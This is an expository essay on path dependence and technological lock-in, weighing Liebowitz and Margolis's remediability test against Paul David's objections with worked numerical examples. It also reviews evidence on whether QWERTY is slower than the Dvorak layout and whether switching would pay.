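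A failure is more likely to persist when an entrepreneur can collect only a small share of the gain from fixing it. Suppose a change costs 40 and an entrepreneur can collect 30 percent of its benefits. If the benefits are 30, the change is not worth making and the old arrangement is no failure. If they are 200, the entrepreneur can collect 60, and somebody will make the change. If they are 100, the entrepreneur can collect only 30, so nobody makes the change and people are worse off by 60 than they could have been. Failures therefore persist whenever the benefits are between 40 and about 133. If the entrepreneur could collect 90 percent, the range would shrink to between 40 and about 44.

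The argument is strongest for markets in which the improvement is large and someone can charge for most of it. It is weak for something like the rule of the road, because nobody without the power to tax could have bought out the Swedish bus companies and recovered the money from motorists. Liebowitz and Margolis confine their claim to markets and say they are less confident about religion, government and slavery.

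Whether an outcome counts as a failure also depends on how cost is defined. A million people who would all like to change formats together may not do so because finding out what everyone plans to do, and getting them to agree, would cost more than the change is worth. Liebowitz and Margolis hold that these costs are like any others. If so, nobody had a feasible alternative, and the outcome was not a failure.

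This step removes many of the coordination problems that worried David, and it is easy to abuse. Williamson warns that economists had given transaction costs a bad name by using them to explain anything after the fact. To guard against this, he compares the costs under one arrangement with the costs under another. A million buyers may be unable to reach an agreement at a reasonable cost, while a manufacturer, a trade association or a government could get them all to switch for much less. If so, the change may still have been worth making despite the high cost of bargaining among the buyers.

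Liebowitz and Margolis's wording has caused some confusion. In their abstract published in 1995, they first ask whether markets make "remediable errors", then describe the third meaning of path dependence as one that implies "irremediable error". In the article itself, third-degree path dependence is by definition remediable. The two words are compatible if "remediable" means that a worthwhile alternative exists and "irremediable" means that the people in the model cannot reach it by themselves. "Irremediable" may also simply be a slip. In the published abstract, they also call the assumptions behind such errors "highly restrictive and implausible", whereas in the version on their website they write, more mildly, that people are likely to overcome the restrictions in practice.

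The lack of a profitable remedy is evidence of a failure only once somebody has shown that the remedy would be worth its cost to everyone together. Nobody can profitably "fix" a standard that is already the best available, and nobody can profit honestly from a change that costs more than it brings. The claim that lock-ins last only when nobody could profitably fix them is therefore a fair summary of the critique only for changes that are worth making.

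### How a better technology could win

In Arthur's payoff table, adopters who look only at today's payoff all pick technology A, and B never gets the chance to overtake it. Liebowitz and Margolis think this is a third-degree error only if knowledge is distributed in an odd way. Somebody must know enough to see the opportunity and yet fail to exploit it, while the adopters know almost nothing except the next adopter's payoff. If nobody knows that B would be better in the long run, the choice of A is at worst second-degree path dependence. If all the adopters know, they may choose B on their own.

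The curves must also cross, which requires the technology that is worse at first to gain more from each additional user than its rival does. Liebowitz and Margolis doubt that this happens often when the gains come from network effects, because additional users would probably add about the same value to either of two rival standards.

Ownership is the most important remedy on their list. They illustrate it with two towns whose firms benefit from being close to each other. The first firms to arrive in a town gain little, but they make it more attractive to later firms. A single landowner can offer the early firms cheap leases, or even pay them to come, and recover the money through higher rents later. The owner of the town with the greater potential can afford to offer more. The owner of a patent or copyright is in the same position.

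Liebowitz and Margolis quantify this using Arthur's table, with payoffs that rise in steps of ten adopters. They calculate that the owner of site A could profitably spend up to 1,450 to attract 100 incoming firms, and the owner of site B up to 2,090. They counted eleven steps instead of ten for the second figure, which should be 1,750, but B's owner could still outspend A's by 300.

The same payments also solve a problem in Arthur's table. If each adopter permanently keeps the payoff available on the day of adoption, adopters who could see the whole table would all wait for the higher payoffs that come later, and neither technology would get started. Someone has to reward the early adopters, and whoever does so can also influence which technology they choose.

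Low introductory prices are the simplest form of such a reward. The owner of a new technology sells it cheaply, or below cost, until enough people use it to make it attractive at a higher price. Leasing can have a similar effect, because a customer who rents a machine can return it if the technology fails to catch on. More of the risk then falls on the owner, who has more influence over whether the technology succeeds. Owners can also advertise, which may help persuade buyers that others will buy too.

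Alliances also influence these expectations, since buyers have more reason to expect a format to last when several manufacturers have committed to it. Sony, for instance, offered Beta to other electronics companies, including the future makers of VHS, before either format had won. If nobody owns a technology, its prospective users may be able to agree among themselves to adopt it, though this gets harder as their number grows.

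A large company may not need anyone else's cooperation to switch keyboard layouts. With thousands of typists, it provides much of its own network, since it can train its staff on one layout and buy machines to match. Liebowitz and Margolis argue that companies like this would have switched to Dvorak if it had offered a significant advantage, an argument that is strongest for companies whose typists stay.

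The last remedy is the adopters' foresight. People bought FM radios in the early 1960s and CD players in the 1980s partly because they could foresee how the market would develop. Liebowitz and Margolis compare these buyers with newlyweds who buy a dinner service for eight before they know three other couples in town.

Foresight works best when everyone gains as more people join, as on a telephone network. Suppose 100 people choose one after another, each can see what the others have done, and all of them know the whole table. The first can safely choose B, since each later person will see that everyone does best by following. If they all choose at once, the result is less certain. Everyone choosing B is an equilibrium, as Liebowitz and Margolis say, but so is everyone choosing A, because a person who expects 99 others to take A would do worse by taking B alone. And if payoffs are fixed at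 adoption, knowing the future does not help the first adopters unless somebody compensates them.

All these remedies are forms of private ordering, in which people correct an outcome through contracts, firms and other voluntary arrangements. Under public ordering, the state corrects it, as in Sweden. Lewin explains that ownership matters so much to private ordering because people who join a network ignore the benefit to its other members, while the network's owner can charge all the members for that benefit and so has a reason to bring newcomers in. He concedes that networks without an owner are a harder case.

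### What it would pay an owner to do

Arthur's table lets us check how well an owner's profit tracks the benefit to everyone. Suppose adopters keep the payoff they get when they adopt, and payoffs rise steadily between the columns. Suppose also that A is free and has no owner, while B has an owner who can charge each adopter a different price or pay them to adopt. This leaves out interest and the expense of running the scheme.

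If *n* people have already adopted B, the next one gets 4 + 0.3*n* from it. While nobody uses A, that person could get 10 from A instead. The most the owner can charge is therefore the difference, 0.3*n* − 6. For the first adopter this is −6, so the owner has to pay them 6. The second costs the owner 5.70, the third 5.40, and so on. The first twenty adopters cost the owner 63 altogether. The 21st will take B for free, and the owner can charge from the 22nd onwards. By the 41st adopter, the owner has recovered exactly the 63.

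Now suppose that 50 people have already chosen A. A offers the next adopter 15, so B's owner must start by paying 11 instead of 6 and must subsidize adopters for longer.

| | Nobody on A yet | 50 people already on A |
|---|---|---|
| What A offers the next adopter | 10 | 15 |
| Number of adopters B's owner must subsidise | 20 | 37 |
| Total subsidy | 63 | about 207 |
| New adopters needed for the owner to break even | 41 | 75 |
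| New adopters at which total payoffs from A and B are equal | 61 | 111 |

B gives a higher total payoff, before any payments to or from the owner, only when the number of new adopters is above the figure in the last row. Fifty early choices of A raise that figure from 61 to 111 and more than triple the subsidy.

Delay can therefore turn an error that was worth fixing into one that is not. Suppose exactly 100 people will ever adopt either technology. At the outset, choosing B for all of them would raise the total payoff by 390. After 19 people have taken A, moving the other 81 to B would still gain about 8, but after 20 have taken A, moving the other 80 would lose about 8. Someone who looks at the market after that, and asks only whether a change would be worth making now, will find nothing wrong with it. It is still a case of third-degree path dependence if anyone knew the table at the start.

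A change can also be profitable without being beneficial. If 50 people are going to adopt and nobody has yet chosen A, B's owner can make a profit of 67.50 by winning all of them. But the total payoff, including that profit, would be 567.50 with B and 622.50 with A. The adopters accept the owner's offers because each of them compares B with an A that has no users. If they had all chosen A, they would have made it more valuable for each other and together been better off by 122.50, which is more than the owner's profit.

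The two problems can occur together. In the market of 100 people, taking over the remaining adopters stops being beneficial once 20 have chosen A, but it remains profitable until 35 have. At that point B's owner would earn 6.50 from a takeover that lowers the total payoff by about 200.

An owner of A would prevent this. If 50 people were going to adopt, the owner of A could offer them up to 622.50 in total and the owner of B only up to 567.50, so A would keep them. In Liebowitz and Margolis's example of the two towns, both sides have owners, and the better site wins. Profit is a less reliable guide when one technology has an owner and the other is free for anyone to use, since nobody has a reason to spend money defending the free one.

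The opposite error occurs if B's owner cannot keep control of the technology for long enough. Suppose that once 40 people use B, competitors learn to copy it and give it away. By then the owner has paid out 63 and earned back only 57. An owner who expected this would never pay the first adopter, and all 100 people would choose A, although B would have been worth 390 more to them.

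## Objections to the remediability test

If economists search a market for third-degree errors, the avoidable kind, and find none, the market may have none, or the definition may be so narrow that hardly any outcome could meet it. David took the second view in his 2000 reply to Liebowitz and Margolis. He thought they had redefined path dependence so that its only serious form almost never occurs.

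### Why would anyone still be there?

In the kind of lock-in that worries Liebowitz and Margolis, everybody knows they would gain by leaving, even after covering the costs of negotiation, guarantees and the move itself. David asks how such a state could last. By assumption, leaving would produce enough to compensate every loser and still leave a surplus, so rational people would already have left. He concludes that such cases either are "as scarce as hens' teeth" or depend on people behaving irrationally or on wildly improbable events.

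David (1999), in *At last, a remedy for chronic QWERTY-skepticism!*, also accuses the critics of circular reasoning. Deirdre McCloskey, an economic historian who shared their doubts, had asked why an insurance company with 3,000 typists had not found it profitable to adopt a better keyboard. David replies that treating the company's inaction as proof that QWERTY is good enough assumes that markets correct their own failures, which is the point in dispute. The company also decides only for itself, in a world where everyone else already uses QWERTY, so its decision is little evidence of whether the whole industry would have been better off with another layout from the start.

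The critics can answer that defining an error is different from predicting how often it occurs. Liebowitz and Margolis define a third-degree error by the existence of a worthwhile alternative. They argue separately that people will usually take the alternative because they can profit from it, much as somebody will soon pick up a banknote lying on a busy pavement. That argument could be wrong without changing the definition. Liebowitz and Margolis deny that their view is "Panglossian", after the character in Voltaire's *Candide* who insists that all is for the best. They write that even one demonstrated case of such an error would deserve study, and that a pattern of them would be of great importance.

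David's objection also doesn't apply to errors that people could have remedied beforehand, a part of the definition that Langlois emphasises in *QWERTY in the Long Run* (2009). Rational behaviour today doesn't rule out such errors.

The remediability test does become circular, however, if the only evidence of what it would cost to leave a standard is that the standard has survived. Williamson warned against this misuse of transaction costs. The cost has to be estimated from other evidence, such as the price of retraining a typist or the experience of a country that made a similar change.

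Lewin defends Liebowitz and Margolis by comparing the dispute to the choice of a null hypothesis, the assumption a statistician keeps until the evidence against it is strong enough. Liebowitz and Margolis start by assuming that a market has made no avoidable error, and David wants to start from the opposite assumption. Lewin likens their assumption to presuming a defendant innocent, and he prefers it because state intervention coerces people. On his reading, Liebowitz and Margolis do not claim to have proved any market efficient.

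The remediability test sets a high standard of proof, so it will miss some avoidable errors, and a low number of documented cases does not show that such errors are rare. Suppose 20 markets out of 100 contain an avoidable error, but historians can document only one error in ten to the required standard. They will find two, the same number they would find if only two markets had gone wrong and the records were perfect.

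David argues that once a historian has shown that network effects or gains from learning were at work, the burden of proof falls on anyone who says the market chose the best available option. His reason is that economists' standard proof that competitive markets are efficient does not hold in either case. He is right about the proof, but its failure is not evidence that the market chose badly, so a historian who alleges an error still has to show that a better option existed.

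### What a law could fix

David complains that Liebowitz and Margolis left out Williamson's distinction between private and public ordering. People who cannot leave a bad state by contract may still be able to do so by law.

For example, the drivers would each gain 20 by changing sides of the road, at a conversion cost of 15. No company could sell them the change, because a driver who refused to pay would benefit as much as everyone else once the country had switched. A law that set a date could move them all at once. If publicity and policing cost another 2 per driver, each would still come out 3 ahead. In this case, the absence of an entrepreneur is not evidence of whether the change is worth making.

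David adds that he has found nobody in the literature on path dependence who thinks public correction is impossible. It may cost more than it is worth, but that is a different objection. He also points out that critics who dismiss path dependence because somebody can always remedy it are relying on the state wherever private parties cannot, which is an odd position for defenders of laissez-faire.

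This objection does not refute the definition of a third-degree error, because the definition does not specify who must carry out the remedy. In a note to their 1995 article, Liebowitz and Margolis describe remediability as a standard for debates about public policy, and a worthwhile traffic law would meet that standard.

David's point weakens the claim that failures are rare more, because the argument for that claim depends on somebody making a profit. Liebowitz and Margolis add only that problems private action can't solve "may not be remediable in any other way". They may be right, but Sweden's switch to driving on the right shows that a state can at least carry out such a change.

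Klein (2007), in *Paul David on Path Dependence*, gives the critics a better answer. Even if he were convinced that markets had chosen the wrong keyboards, nuclear reactors and farming methods, he would still want David to name a feasible alternative. He asks for evidence that government bodies are any less likely than markets to get stuck with a poor standard, and he thinks politics makes this far more likely. Another note by Liebowitz and Margolis, which cites Williamson, contains one possible reason: politicians may deliberately make a bargain over who gets what hard to alter, so that the parties keep to it. A law that moved an industry to a new standard could become just as hard to change. But Klein relies on the general findings of political economists and does not compare standards set by governments with those chosen by markets.

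*Unlocking Technology*, an article in the *Journal of Competition Law and Economics*, goes further and argues that consumers can coordinate among themselves, which would end the lock-in and make state intervention unnecessary. Such coordination is more plausible among a few large firms than among several million motorists.

### Costs that someone could have avoided

Many early computer programs stored the year as two digits. They would record 2000 as 00 and might treat it as 1900, producing wrong ages, interest payments and delivery dates. In the late 1990s firms and governments paid programmers to find and repair the faulty code. David expected the worldwide cost to reach about $300 billion.

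An economist who took the situation in 1998 as given would have approved of most of this spending, because rewriting the old programs from scratch would usually have cost more than repairing them, and letting them fail could have been worse still. David objects that this counts the repairs purely as productive investment, when part of the money paid for earlier mistakes. Other date formats might have been trivial to modify. Economists who worry only about states that are worth leaving at today's cost overlook the cost of leaving, even where somebody could have avoided it at the outset.

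McCloskey thought $300 billion was small compared with the world economy, and even smaller compared with what India could gain by adopting American methods in education and electronics. David replied that the sum was about equal to a decade of foreign direct investment in emerging markets, which economists do not usually consider trivial.

How much of the repair bill was avoidable depends on what it would have cost to act earlier. Suppose a firm could have stored years as four digits in 1970 at an extra cost of 1, but used two and paid 10 for repairs in 1999. At 5 percent interest, the repair bill was worth about 2.4 in 1970, so four digits would have been cheaper. At 9 percent it was worth only about 0.8, so two digits were the better choice even with perfect foresight. Two digits would also have been the better choice at 5 percent if the firm thought the program had less than about a 40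 percent chance of still running in 1999.

Liebowitz and Margolis can accept such cases without changing their definition. If the firm knew in 1970 that four digits would be cheaper in the long run, the error was third-degree, and if it could not have known, the error was second-degree. The year 2000 was foreseeable, so some of the repair bill may well have resulted from third-degree errors. But a firm that wrote its own software would have paid for much of the repair itself, so it had a reason to get the decision right. The repairs are a better example of market failure where one firm's dates caused trouble in other firms' systems.

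In most of the technological histories David discusses, the pioneers could not have foreseen what others would build on their work. The groups behind Beta and VHS, for example, did not anticipate how important recorded films and video rental shops would become. Lewin classes such cases as second-degree path dependence and sees no obvious lesson in them for policy. Klein likewise asks why anyone should care about an outcome that people could not have foreseen and cannot now change at a profit. David answers that economists also advise people who have not yet committed themselves. Someone about to adopt a standard can allow for the chance of expensive repairs later, even if nobody was to blame for past ones.

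### Adding up the whole path

David also thinks the critics look for failures in the wrong place when they ask to see a market stuck in a grossly inefficient state. People notice problems as they develop and find ways around them, a process he calls "path-constrained melioration", meaning improvement within the limits set by earlier choices. By the time an economist examines a standard, its users may have removed most of its faults, at considerable expense.

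Suppose that standard B would have been worth 10 a year from the beginning. Users instead adopted A, which was worth 6 in the first year, and spent 1.5 a year for four years on improvements that raised its value to 7, 8, 9 and then 10. From the fifth year on, A is as good as B, so nobody has a reason to switch. But by then users have lost 10 in benefits and spent 6 on improvements, a total of 16 before interest. For the same reason, David argues that a fair assessment of QWERTY would compare the layouts on manual typewriters and on each later generation of machines, not only on today's computers.

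This objection applies to anyone who asks only whether changing now would be worthwhile, but not to Liebowitz and Margolis's formal definition of path efficiency, which counts everything from the time of the choice onwards and so includes the 16.

David's complaint about the critics' labels is more convincing. He says their first two degrees don't separate processes that depend on their history from those that don't. The firm that keeps its old machine, for example, shows first-degree path dependence in the critics' sense. But if every firm eventually buys the same new model, whatever it owned before, the process is not path dependent in David's sense. So the critics say path dependence is everywhere and mostly harmless partly because they use the term more broadly than he does.

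Comparing whole paths is the right method in principle, but it is extremely hard to apply. It requires working out what would have happened on the path not taken, and David accepts that for a standard embedded throughout the economy, this means imagining a different economy. Lewin goes further and doubts that anyone can value technologies that have not been invented yet. A standard that looks inferior today might lead to discoveries that its rival would not.

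David prefers a more modest kind of research. A historian looks for a moment when several paths were open, any of which would have lasted, and shows that whoever determined the outcome gave little weight to the long-run consequences. To claim that the market was likely to fail, the historian must also show that the feedback kept prices from guiding people to the best path. This research can explain how an industry might have gone wrong, but it can't measure how much anyone lost.

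The critics saw this as an evasion. In *How the Lock-In Movement Went off the Tracks* (2010), they accused David of keeping path dependence too abstract for any observation to count against it. Vienneau (2010), in *Continued Balderdash From Liebowitz And Margolis*, quotes the passage and calls it a misrepresentation. He replies that David had asked only for an exact definition, and that economists already use the same family of mathematical models to describe how workers move between jobs and families between wealth classes.

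In *The Troubled Path of the Lock-In Movement*, Liebowitz and Margolis (2013) add that David and others now say that their theories need no empirical support and that market failure was never an important part of their work. That is unfair to David, who wrote in 2000 that only empirical research could show how much of the economy is path dependent. But his emphasis had changed since 1985, when he wrote that the market had settled on the wrong keyboard. By 1999 he thought the argument over that claim was a distraction. He also promised a detailed reply to the critics' evidence about QWERTY, but Lewin complains that the reply had still not appeared more than nine years after they published the evidence.

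### Keeping options open

David says that when increasing returns are strong, a government could try to delay the market's commitment until people know more about the alternatives. He thinks its best role may be to improve the information that firms, consumers and public agencies have when they choose. This is almost the opposite of picking winning technologies, which the critics suspected a belief in lock-in would lead governments to do.

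Suppose two technologies look equally promising, but one will turn out to be worth 100 and the other 60. Choosing now is worth 80 on average. If waiting a year would reveal the better one and the delay cost 10, waiting would be worth 90. If the delay cost 25, waiting would be worth only 75, and choosing at once would be better. Lock-in matters because it prevents people from correcting a mistake. If they could instead switch after a year at a cost of 8, choosing at once would be worth 96 on average, which is more than waiting would be worth even with the cheaper delay.

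David acknowledges that waiting deprives people of the technology in the meantime, and that much depends on how quickly new information arrives. Lewin thinks David expects too much of officials, who would have to know what kind of information was coming and when there was enough of it. The delay might itself be the accident that puts an industry on a worse path. Lewin also asks why officials who do know something useful shouldn't just publish it. David could agree, since publishing is one way of improving the information people have. Lewin's objection is much stronger against officials who hold a market back than against those who publish what they know.

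Margolis and Liebowitz (1997), in *An Overview of Path Dependence*, observe that people facing a lasting commitment already invest in choosing well, as part of ordinary rational behaviour. This is true as far as the buyer's own interests go, but buyers may test unfamiliar technologies too little, as in Cowan's model, because what they learn also benefits others. A government could pay for more trials without delaying anyone's purchase or deciding which technology should win.

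### What they still disagree about

David and his critics are closer than their language suggests. Both expect people to leave a bad state quickly when everyone knows about it and can gain by leaving. Neither wants the government to pick winners. Liebowitz and Margolis accept that avoidable errors are possible in theory and say their frequency is an empirical question.

Scholars still disagree about how often markets commit too early to standards that nobody owns, and how much people then spend on living with them. To find out, historians need to know which alternatives were available at the time, what people knew about them and what it would have cost to switch. *Lock-In, Path Dependence, and Efficiency* (Klein 2010) quotes Dan Bogart's review of Puffert's book on railway gauges, the distances between the rails. In Bogart's view, Puffert refutes the idea that those who chose the gauges had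 perfect foresight, but also shows that they understood the feedback effects and tried to use them to establish the gauge they preferred. It is still unclear whether they chose efficiently.

Historians can sometimes test a particular claim more directly. Kay used simulation to study the keyboard. In a 2013 comment quoted in Kay's *Lock-in, path dependence, and the internationalization of QWERTY*, Margolis suggested applying the same technique to French and German texts to find out whether Sholes's solution also worked for the European versions of his layout.

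## Evidence from keyboards, other standards and market experiments

The economist Neil Kay worked out how to use a computer to test the layout of a nineteenth-century typewriter. His results bear on whether QWERTY was a good layout when Sholes devised it. They can't show whether it is inferior on today's machines, and even if it is, it may not be worth replacing. People on both sides of the dispute over QWERTY have often used evidence about one of these questions to answer another.

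### Was QWERTY a good layout in 1873?

The typebars of Sholes's machine hung in a ring, and each swung up to the paper when the typist pressed its key. Two bars were most likely to jam if they hung side by side and the typist struck them in quick succession. Kay confirmed this in repeated trials on an 1896 Remington. Sholes had 44 bars for the 26 letters and some figures and punctuation marks. He could separate some letters with a figure or a comma, but he had too few of these to separate them all, so some letters had to be neighbours. In the 1896 machine, which had 42 bars, sixteen letters hung in an unbroken run: QAZSXDCFVGBHNJMK. Very few English words contain two neighbours from this run next to each other, in either order. H and N are both common letters, for example, but they seldom occur together outside names like John.

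Kay thinks Sholes looked for rare letter pairs that he could safely put together, which Kay calls the infrequency principle. Many histories say instead that Sholes worked from a list of the most common pairs and tried to keep them apart, but Kay calculated that this would have worked little better than scattering the letters at random.

In *QWERTY and the search for optimality*, Kay (2013) reports how often someone copying Mark Twain's *Life on the Mississippi*, a book of about 145,000 words, would have struck two neighbouring type bars in a row. His count was 146 for QWERTY, or about once every thousand words, and 2,358 for the Dvorak layout on the same kind of machine, or about once every sixty words. For Dickens's *A Tale of Two Cities*, typed on the 1896 machine, his counts were 158 for QWERTY, 5,099 for Dvorak and 9,649 for an alphabetical keyboard.

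Kay also tested the European versions, as Margolis had suggested. The German layout, for instance, swaps Y and Z, which puts Y between A and S in the ring. He concluded that the Italian, French and German layouts each suited their own language at least as well as any of the others would have.

The comparison with Dvorak is a little unfair, because he designed his layout some sixty years later for a different mechanism. The comparison with the alphabetical layout is more informative, because Sholes started with that layout and gave it up. It is very hard to believe that QWERTY's arrangement was luck, or that anyone in 1873 could have done much better at preventing jams. But the counts measure only jams, and a layout that never jams could still be slow to type on.

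*Hidden in Plain Sight* (Galbraith and Kay, 2025) examines about six hundred letters, accounts, patent applications and legal papers that a member of Densmore's family had given to a museum in Milwaukee. These documents are hard to reconcile with the popular story that Sholes arranged the keys to slow typists down, because they show that he worried a great deal about speed. In 1877 he calculated that 60 words a minute meant six letters a second, and warned that losing a twelfth of a second on each letter would cut the speed to 30 words a minute (the correct figure is 40). The documents also contain what may be the first complaint about switching costs in typing. In November 1872, before Remington had made a single machine, Densmore wrote that the new keyboard had forced him to "unlearn as well as learn", and that it was better to have all the keyboards alike.

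The letters hardly mention the reasons for the layout. Galbraith and Kay infer that the partners were guarding a trade secret. They could not patent an abstract principle, and patenting the layout itself would have revealed the principle, so their 1878 patent shows QWERTY in a drawing but claims only the mechanism. This is possible, but the partners may also have left the reasons out because they didn't think them important, and in 1877 they were still discussing changes that would have altered the layout.

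In *Separating Myth from Probability in the Origins and Evolution of QWERTY*, Kay (2011) described the layout as close to the best available answer to "a serious but transient problem", and took this as strong support for David and Arthur. By 2013, drawing on much the same evidence, he thought it counted against them, because the layout had been designed deliberately and had not arisen by accident.

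His earlier reading is closer to David's theory, in which a deliberate choice can still be a historical accident. Sholes was not thinking about how people would type once typewriters stopped jamming. Galbraith and Kay accept that the infrequency principle lost much of its importance after 1900, when machines that let the typist see the print replaced the old kind, yet QWERTY remained in use. Kay's counts do refute the cruder version of the story, in which the market adopted a bad layout by chance.

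Kay had published his first article on the subject, *Rerun the Tape of History and QWERTY Always Wins*, earlier in 2013, and the journal *Research Policy* printed replies. Arthur wrote in his reply that QWERTY had become the focus of a proxy war over the role of government in the economy. Jean-Philippe Vergne's reply, *QWERTY Is Dead; Long Live Path Dependence*, was willing to give up the example but not the theory. Vergne and Rodolphe Durand had already argued that researchers should test path dependence with simulations and experiments instead of historical cases.

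Kay's simulation does not fully support the claim in his title, because it simulates typing but not the market. It shows that QWERTY suited machines with a ring of typebars, but it cannot show that buyers would always have preferred QWERTY machines of that kind to machines without typebars.

Typing contests give some idea of how rival keyboards compared in practice. *Typing Errors* (1996), an article by Liebowitz and Margolis in the American libertarian magazine *Reason*, draws on newspaper accounts of them. In August 1888 Frank McGurrin, the best-known Remington typist, won a contest in New York at 95.8 words a minute, ahead of two others at 95.2 and 93.8. The following February, Thomas Osborne typed 142 words a minute for five minutes on a Caligraph, which had a different layout, and George McBride typed 129 blindfolded, also on a Caligraph. So other keyboards had touch typists too, which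 weakens any account in which QWERTY won because it alone had them.

Liebowitz and Margolis conclude that the other keyboards competed and "just couldn't surpass QWERTY". Yet in the speeds they quote, Osborne typed far faster on the Caligraph than McGurrin did on QWERTY. This doesn't prove that the Caligraph had the better layout, because the typists, texts and occasions were different, but it isn't evidence that QWERTY won on speed.

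They argue more convincingly that a faster keyboard had an opportunity to enter the market. In the 1880s and 1890s most offices that bought a typewriter had no typist yet, and manufacturers ran placement services for typists as late as 1923. A company with a clearly faster keyboard could have trained typists on it and supplied them with the machine. No company succeeded this way, which suggests that any advantage of the Ideal keyboard was not large, though this is far from a test of the keyboard itself.

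### Is QWERTY slower than Dvorak now?

The belief that QWERTY is badly inferior rests mostly on a 1944 US Navy retraining experiment, the source of the claim that retraining on Dvorak pays for itself in ten days. David's article repeats that claim, and Liebowitz and Margolis treat it as what makes the article an allegation of third-degree path dependence. When they looked for the study, neither the Library of Congress nor the National Archives could produce it. A copy eventually turned up at Dvorak International, in the attic of a Vermont farmhouse.

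According to their Reason article, the Navy retrained fourteen typists on newly overhauled Dvorak machines for two hours a day. They started at 32 words a minute and after 83 hours had reached 56, an improvement of 75 percent. Another eighteen typists started at 29 words a minute and improved by 28 percent with further training on QWERTY.

These two figures are not comparable. For the Dvorak group, the experimenters compared each typist's first test with the last. For the QWERTY group, they compared the average of the first four tests with the average of the last four, because three of the typists had scored zero at the start. Beginners improve quickly, so averaging raised the starting speed, and Liebowitz and Margolis calculate that this alone cut the measured gain almost in half. Without it, the QWERTY improvement would be around 50 percent. Differences between the typists may explain some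 of the remaining gap. The Navy recorded IQ and dexterity only for the Dvorak group, whose dexterity was well above average although they typed badly, so they had much room to improve on any keyboard. In its report, the Navy also mentions two earlier experiments but dismisses them as "not truly fair tests".

August Dvorak, then a lieutenant commander and the Navy's leading expert on time-and-motion studies, ran the experiment himself. According to a later history cited by Galbraith and Kay, he also wrote the report. He owned the patent on the layout and had received at least $130,000 in research money for his earlier work on it. The Navy ordered several thousand Dvorak typewriters because of the results, but the Treasury blocked the order.

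The results also seem too good to be true. An investment that pays for itself in ten working days pays for itself about 23 times in a year, and Liebowitz and Margolis ask why any employer with a large typing pool would turn down a return of 2,200 percent. David objects, with some justification, to treating employers' inaction as proof that nothing is wrong. But his explanation, that trained typists leave, doesn't work for a return this large, because the employer would be ahead even if the typist left a month after her training ended.

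In 1956 Earle Strong, a professor at Pennsylvania State University, tested the Dvorak layout again for the General Services Administration, which handles purchasing for the US government. He retrained ten government typists on Dvorak for four hours a day. They needed well over 25 days, or more than 100 hours, to regain their old speeds. They then continued training, while ten QWERTY typists of similar skill began further training on QWERTY. The QWERTY typists improved faster and had better control of their accuracy. Strong concluded that training on Dvorak would never pay for itself, and that the government should give its typists more practice on QWERTY.

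This was a sensible design for the government's decision about how to use its typists' training time, but it is less good at showing which layout is faster. When Strong compared the two groups' progress, the QWERTY typists were starting a course, while the Dvorak typists were already 100 hours into one, by which time further gains usually come slowly.

Dvorak's supporters also doubt that Strong was neutral. Interesting Thing of the Day's *The Dvorak keyboard layout* reports their complaint that Liebowitz and Margolis left out relevant facts about him. *Dvorak keyboard*, an internet forum thread, quotes a claim that old letters cast doubt on his impartiality. This is weak evidence against Strong, but his study is also weak evidence against Dvorak because it included only twenty typists. It would have been better if somebody had repeated it.

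Two smaller tests support Strong's finding on how long retraining takes. In 1973, after 104 hours on Dvorak, six typists at Western Electric were 2.6 percent faster than they had been before. In a 1978 study at Oregon State University, typists had regained up to 97.6 percent of their old speed after 100 hours. Neither test had a comparison group that spent the same time practising on QWERTY.

Estimates of Dvorak's speed advantage over QWERTY are fairly consistent. Kay lists estimates of 2.3, 5 and 6.2 percent, which Liebowitz and Margolis took from the ergonomics literature. *Why Alphabetic Keyboards Are Not Easy to Use* (Norman and Fisher, 1981) simulated an expert typist and put Dvorak about 5 percent ahead. In the same simulation, some alphabetical layouts came within 2 percent of QWERTY, so layout seems to matter little to an expert. *The Standard and Dvorak Keyboards Revisited* (West,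 1998) tested the same eight experienced typists on both keyboards and found Dvorak 4.0 percent faster, though they typed common pairs of letters rather than ordinary text.

Galbraith and Kay argue for QWERTY on other grounds. Typists are generally faster when consecutive letters fall to different hands, and QWERTY alternates hands on four of the five most common three-letter sequences, including "the" and "and". By their count, it does better on this measure than Dvorak and several later designs. But five sequences are a small sample, and Dvorak still does slightly better in tests and simulations of actual typing.

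QWERTY is probably about 2 to 6 percent slower. Liebowitz and Margolis (1990), in *The Fable of the Keys*, conclude that it is about as good a design as any alternative. Kay replied in 2011 that competition is about small advantages, and that a product which performs 2 to 6 percent better should normally win unless something blocks it. That would be true of petrol, where a driver can switch to a better brand at the next pump, but a typist has to spend a hundred hours retraining before benefiting from a better keyboard.

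### Would it pay to switch?

Suppose a typist spends 100 hours retraining and then types 4 percent faster. Every 100 hours of typing now produce what used to take 104, so she makes up the lost time after 2,500 hours of typing.

| Gain in speed | Typing needed to recover 100 hours | At 1,000 hours of typing a year | At 250 hours of typing a year |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2% | 5,000 hours | 5 years | 20 years |
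| 4% | 2,500 hours | 2.5 years | 10 years |
| 6% | about 1,700 hours | 1.7 years | 6.7 years |

These figures leave out interest and any delay between the end of training and the typist reaching her new speed. Even so, they are much longer than the Navy's ten days. Norman and Fisher thought an improvement of about 5 percent too small to justify changing.

That conclusion may be too hasty for people who typed all day. If retraining made a full-time typist 4 percent faster, 100 hours of it would save 40 hours a year, a better return than most investments offer. An employer whose typists left within two years would lose money, as David's account of general skills predicts, but one with a settled staff would profit. The best argument against retraining is Strong's finding that typists would also have become faster by practising on QWERTY, without first losing the speed they had. If 100 hours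 of that practice would also have made them 4 percent faster, changing layouts had no advantage. His study suggests this, but the argument depends entirely on its twenty typists.

Most people today type much less than that, and relearning still takes considerable time. Anderson, Mirka and colleagues (2009), in *Analysis of Alternative Keyboards Using Learning Curves*, asked sixteen regular keyboard users to copy a short passage several times on different keyboards. It took them about 40 seconds on QWERTY and 181 seconds on their fifth attempt with Dvorak. Extrapolating their learning curve suggests they would need roughly seven hours of practice to match their QWERTY time. The estimate rises to over seventy hours if one uses the slower rate of improvement of three other volunteers, who made twenty attempts. All of them copied the same three sentences repeatedly, so even the larger figure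 may be too low for ordinary typing.

The reasons QWERTY persists have also changed. In David's account, typists, employers and schools each waited for the others to switch. Now anyone can change a computer's layout to Dvorak in its settings, for free and without asking anybody, but very few people do. They would still encounter QWERTY on other people's machines, but coordination is a much smaller obstacle than it was in 1932. Galbraith and Kay point to a study of 168,000 volunteers in which the largest group were slow, careful typists, who have little to gain from a faster layout.

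A child who has not yet learned any layout has nothing to unlearn, so an advantage of 4 percent over a lifetime might be worth having. The studies on this are poor. Dvorak compared twelve- and thirteen-year-olds learning his layout at a university's experimental school with QWERTY pupils at ordinary high schools, who took different tests and had lessons of a different length. Even in that comparison, the Dvorak pupils' advantage seemed to shrink as the training went on.

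### VHS and Betamax

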